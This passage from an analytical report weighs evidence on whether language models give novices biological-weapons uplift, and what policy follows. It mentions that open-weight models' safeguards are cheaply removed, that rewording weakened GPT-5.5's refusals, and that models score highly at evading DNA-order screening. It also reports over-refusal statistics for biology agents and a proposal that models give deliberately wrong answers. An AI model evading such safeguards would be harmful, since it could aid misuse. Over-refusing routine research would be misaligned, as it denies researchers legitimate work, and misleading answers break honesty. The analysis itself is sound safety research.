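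Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later analysed the participants' chats and gave more weight to wrong advice as an explanation for the results. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that missing hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. Better models can fix wrong advice fairly directly, but poor manual skill may need practice however good the model is. They also found that advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, with a 2026 model recommending the correct DNA fragments where an earlier one had recommended the wrong ones.

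Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. Their argument is an informed judgement, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than a measurement. The trial supports them on cell culture, but about 94% of the novices failed the core sequence, with or without models, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle over eight weeks. The trial can't settle the disputed question of how much of that obstacle would remain if the advice were correct.

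Weak prompting may also have held people back. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, but their use during it ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (small pieces of text). According to image records, which do not cover Claude, about 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong. By contrast, some of the novices in the computer study had experience evaluating or prompting language models, which may have made them better at using the models than ordinary novices.

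Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link, since it is consistent with heavier users having anything from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality, since a few good questions could help more than hundreds of vague ones.

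### What neither study covers

Participants in both studies started with much of the work already done. The computer study gave them a defined problem, and the trial gave them a fully equipped laboratory whose inventory included the right materials. Neither study tested whether a novice could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. The trial also divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even the people who completed the core sequence had not carried out a whole project.

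In other ways, the trial was harder than real conditions might be. Participants worked alone, could not ask anyone for advice, and had to stop after eight weeks. Outside the trial, a determined person could take longer or find a collaborator.

Neither study tested experts as users, so the two studies don't show whether models help trained people more or less than novices. This is a large omission. Someone with laboratory training could recognise more of the errors and carry out good advice more reliably, but might benefit less because they already know much of what the models offer.

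The models are also old by now. Even GPT-5 became available to the trial's participants only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest, but a novice would still have to carry out the better advice in the lab. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. It does not test whether a novice at the bench would finish more work with the agents' help.

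## What follows for policy

Cai recommended no policy in the talk. Cai warned that "without mitigations" models could give novices easy uplift, but did not say which mitigations would help or who should impose them. Cai does not appear to have published a personal view on policy since, and the MATS mentor page describes only Cai's work. The proposals below come from two papers Cai co-wrote, one with five other people and one with 18, so they don't show what Cai alone would recommend.

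### Different rules for different capabilities

In the ABC-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues list several possible mitigations. Developers could test models before release, remove dangerous material from the training data, make a trained model "unlearn" it, or build in other safeguards. DNA manufacturers could screen orders more strictly. The paper doesn't rank these options or estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

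Liu and colleagues are more specific about the three abilities they tested. They suggest restricting Screening Evasion for all users and offering Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot in tiers, so that what a model will do depends on who is asking. An anonymous user might get a general explanation of how to join DNA fragments, while a researcher with a verified identity and employer could get a finished design. Banks run similar "know your customer" checks, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had already proposed them for dual-use AI in 2024.

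The split is sensible because biologists join DNA fragments every day, but few people have a good reason to disguise a dangerous sequence from a manufacturer. Some do, such as the people who test the screening, so even this restriction would probably need exceptions.

Developers have started to vet users. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access programmes for advanced capabilities, alongside general monitoring of accounts.

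Stricter DNA screening works whichever model a person used, even if they used none. But the best models already outscore most experts at evading such screening, so manufacturers would have to keep improving their checks as models improve. The United States has moved toward stricter screening. Its new rules on ordering synthetic DNA have drawn "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

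### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Tiered access requires someone to control who can use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can vet users, block requests and tighten the rules later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), then run and modify the model on their own machines, so the developer cannot check who is using it or recall the copies.

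In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes a test of several such models. Her team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and their safeguards easy and cheap to remove. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra thinks it is unclear whether this work will ever succeed.

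An across-the-board restriction comes too late for some models. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored at least twice the expert average on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task, and neither refused to any substantial extent. Because their weights are already public, the restriction can cover only future models, and only if every developer that releases weights adopts it. Removing dangerous material before training may work better for open-weight models than teaching them to refuse, because the model would have less dangerous knowledge to reveal if someone removed its refusals. However, it could also make the model worse at legitimate biology.

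Guerra recommends putting obstacles along the whole route to an attack. Her team proposes four layers: managing access to information, keeping materials such as synthetic DNA from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and deterring attacks by being able to respond quickly and trace them to their source. Only the first layer depends mainly on AI developers.

### Prove it safe or add stronger guardrails

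*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ends by calling on governments and AI developers to show that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or else to put much stronger guardrails in place before the models become widely accessible.

This moves the burden of proof onto developers. Low benchmark scores would help show that a model makes no meaningful difference, but frontier models no longer get them. A laboratory trial could put an upper bound on the uplift, but Active Site's trial left a wide range of possible effects after eight weeks. In practice, then, developers of frontier models would mostly have to strengthen their guardrails. The paper also doesn't define "meaningfully" or specify who would judge the evidence.

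The demand is based partly on the figure of 89.6%, which the abstract gives as the share of participants who "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty.

The difference matters because the researchers didn't ask participants specifically about safeguards. After each task, participants wrote free-text notes in response to a list of prompts, one of which was about when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. The researchers then used automated methods, including language models, to label the notes. The label for difficulty with safeguards applied to 10.4% of participants who had access to models. The other 89.6% could include people who got past a safeguard easily, people who never met one, and people who met one and didn't mention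 it.

The labels also look noisy. They record a model's refusal for 24.7% of participants with models and for 22.1% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no models. Some of the internet-only participants may have been recalling earlier tasks, or the label may reflect something else.

Taken at face value, the labels give the claim some support. The percentages fit 19 people with a refusal and eight with difficulty, so at least 11 people mentioned a refusal without mentioning trouble getting past it. That is a much smaller and less certain finding than 89.6% of everyone. A direct measurement would count how often a safeguard blocked a request and how often the person still got the same information later. The researchers logged nearly all the queries, so they may have had the data to do this, but the paper doesn't report these counts.

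The paper also suggests that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The study did not compare the two. Deliberately wrong answers would also mislead, without warning, any honest researcher the system misclassified as a threat.

### How scores reach developers' decisions

Developers' reports are the clearest sign that they care about the scores. Liu and colleagues note that ABC-Bench tasks appear in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 and in OpenAI's 2025 reports on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. The Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism calls results of this kind "influential" in recent decisions to add safeguards.

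The best-documented decision came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Anthropic designed this level for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary. It did not claim that Claude Opus 4 could give such help, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

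Outsiders find it hard to check such decisions. As Epoch AI points out, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% with only the internet in one of its uplift trials, and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that, or 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Scores may have been able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range. Anthropic still disclosed more than most companies, with ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 against OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI found no published biological evaluations from four of the eight companies it examined in June 2025.

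Outside testers can make up for some of this. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On written tests, the newer version scored at or near the top of all the models SecureBio had tested, and it rarely refused to answer. On a test about practical work with high-concern human pathogens, it scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 had refused 35%.

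OpenAI had switched off its content filters for the assessment, so that gap doesn't show that it had made the model less cautious. SecureBio warns about the disabled filters when it compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that it divides into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. GPT-5.5 answered the harmless prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 but refused fewer of the harmful ones. Because GPT-5.4's refusals included those made by its filters, SecureBio draws no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

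Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the models. They found that GPT-5.5 discussed concepts but usually left out practical detail. Rewording requests weakened some refusals, and some of the "safer" answers still contained dual-use information. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

The scientists judged that this behaviour probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that the model may still help experienced people, who can supply the practical detail themselves. In one exchange, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real study that had not yet been published. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remains a critical concern. It does not say whether OpenAI should release the model or what OpenAI changed as a result.

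This finding is awkward for tiered access, which gives the most help to trained people. Checking identity and employer would stop an anonymous stranger, but it can't establish what a qualified scientist intends to do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises a related worry. Citing a 2025 paper by Cai and others, it argues that agents able to run biological AI models could help novices use those models and let experts test far more designs. A tiered system would therefore need to keep monitoring people after giving them access.

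### Is precaution enough of a reason?

Epoch AI asked in 2025 whether the tests justified Anthropic's stricter protections. It concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, because the tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. It still found Anthropic's decision "largely justified", because the tests made the risk plausible and nobody could rule it out. (Epoch AI thanks several SecureBio staff for feedback on the piece.)

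Precaution is a reasonable answer when the possible harm is enormous, but "we can't rule it out" covers a huge range of probabilities. Roughly, a safeguard is worth having if

chance of harm × share of that chance it removes × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, and a safeguard halves that chance. The safeguard is then worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $50 million a year. If the added chance is 1 in a million, the same safeguard is worth $500,000 a year, and policymakers cannot tell from any benchmark which of the two cases they face.

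Sceptics think an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the gravest warnings rest on "limited evidence and theoretical problems". Successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the skills and resources. But the article also points out that AI could help these people gain the skills they lack, so the rarity of past attacks is only partly reassuring.

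In its essay on the evidence hierarchy, SecureBio replies to critics of its tests that the alternatives are worse or slower. Tests are better evidence than arguments from first principles, and they are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory studies. They can also help rule out dangerous abilities. These are good reasons to run the tests, but they become less useful for ruling out dangerous abilities as scores rise. If developers add protections whenever they can't rule out a risk, and high scores never rule it out, then no benchmark result for a frontier model could justify relaxing those protections.

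If a large laboratory trial with current models found little or no uplift, a developer would have a reason to loosen some restrictions. A clear benefit to novices would be a reason to tighten them. Hong and colleagues call for checks in the physical world as models improve and people get better at using them. Their result covers only mid-2025 models, so it can't settle the question for long.

One possible funder for such trials is Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab may need to judge.

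### The cost to legitimate research

Safeguards also slow biologists' work. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses frontier models for bioengineering, complains in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle is not neutral, since American Wetware helped LatchBio, a biology software company, build the benchmark that the post announces.

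The benchmark supports the complaint. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, fictional projects that conceal a hazard. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the red-team tasks.

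LatchBio attributes the higher refusal rate on routine tasks to surface wording. Routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen" that set off a filter, while the people who wrote the red-team tasks avoided obvious warning signs. As further evidence, LatchBio notes that combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks (a correlation of 0.91). But this would also happen if some models were more cautious than others. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence for LatchBio's explanation.

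Not all of these refusals were mistakes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, cautions that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. The red-team tasks were also meant to be hard to spot, so the safeguards look worse in this comparison than they would against cruder requests.

A total refusal rate therefore says little about whether a safeguard works. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 frontier models, also uses a measure called Youden's J. For refusals, it amounts to

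J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

J is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything therefore has J = 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has J = 0.5, although it refuses far fewer requests. A regulator who rewarded high refusal rates would favour the model that refuses everything, which is useless to biologists and doesn't distinguish threats from routine experiments.

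In LatchBio's test, filters that act before the model processes a request blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model refused only another 4%. Tiered access, which would let vetted researchers work with lighter filters, could therefore recover much of the lost work. It would not help catch the concealed hazards that both the filters and the models missed.
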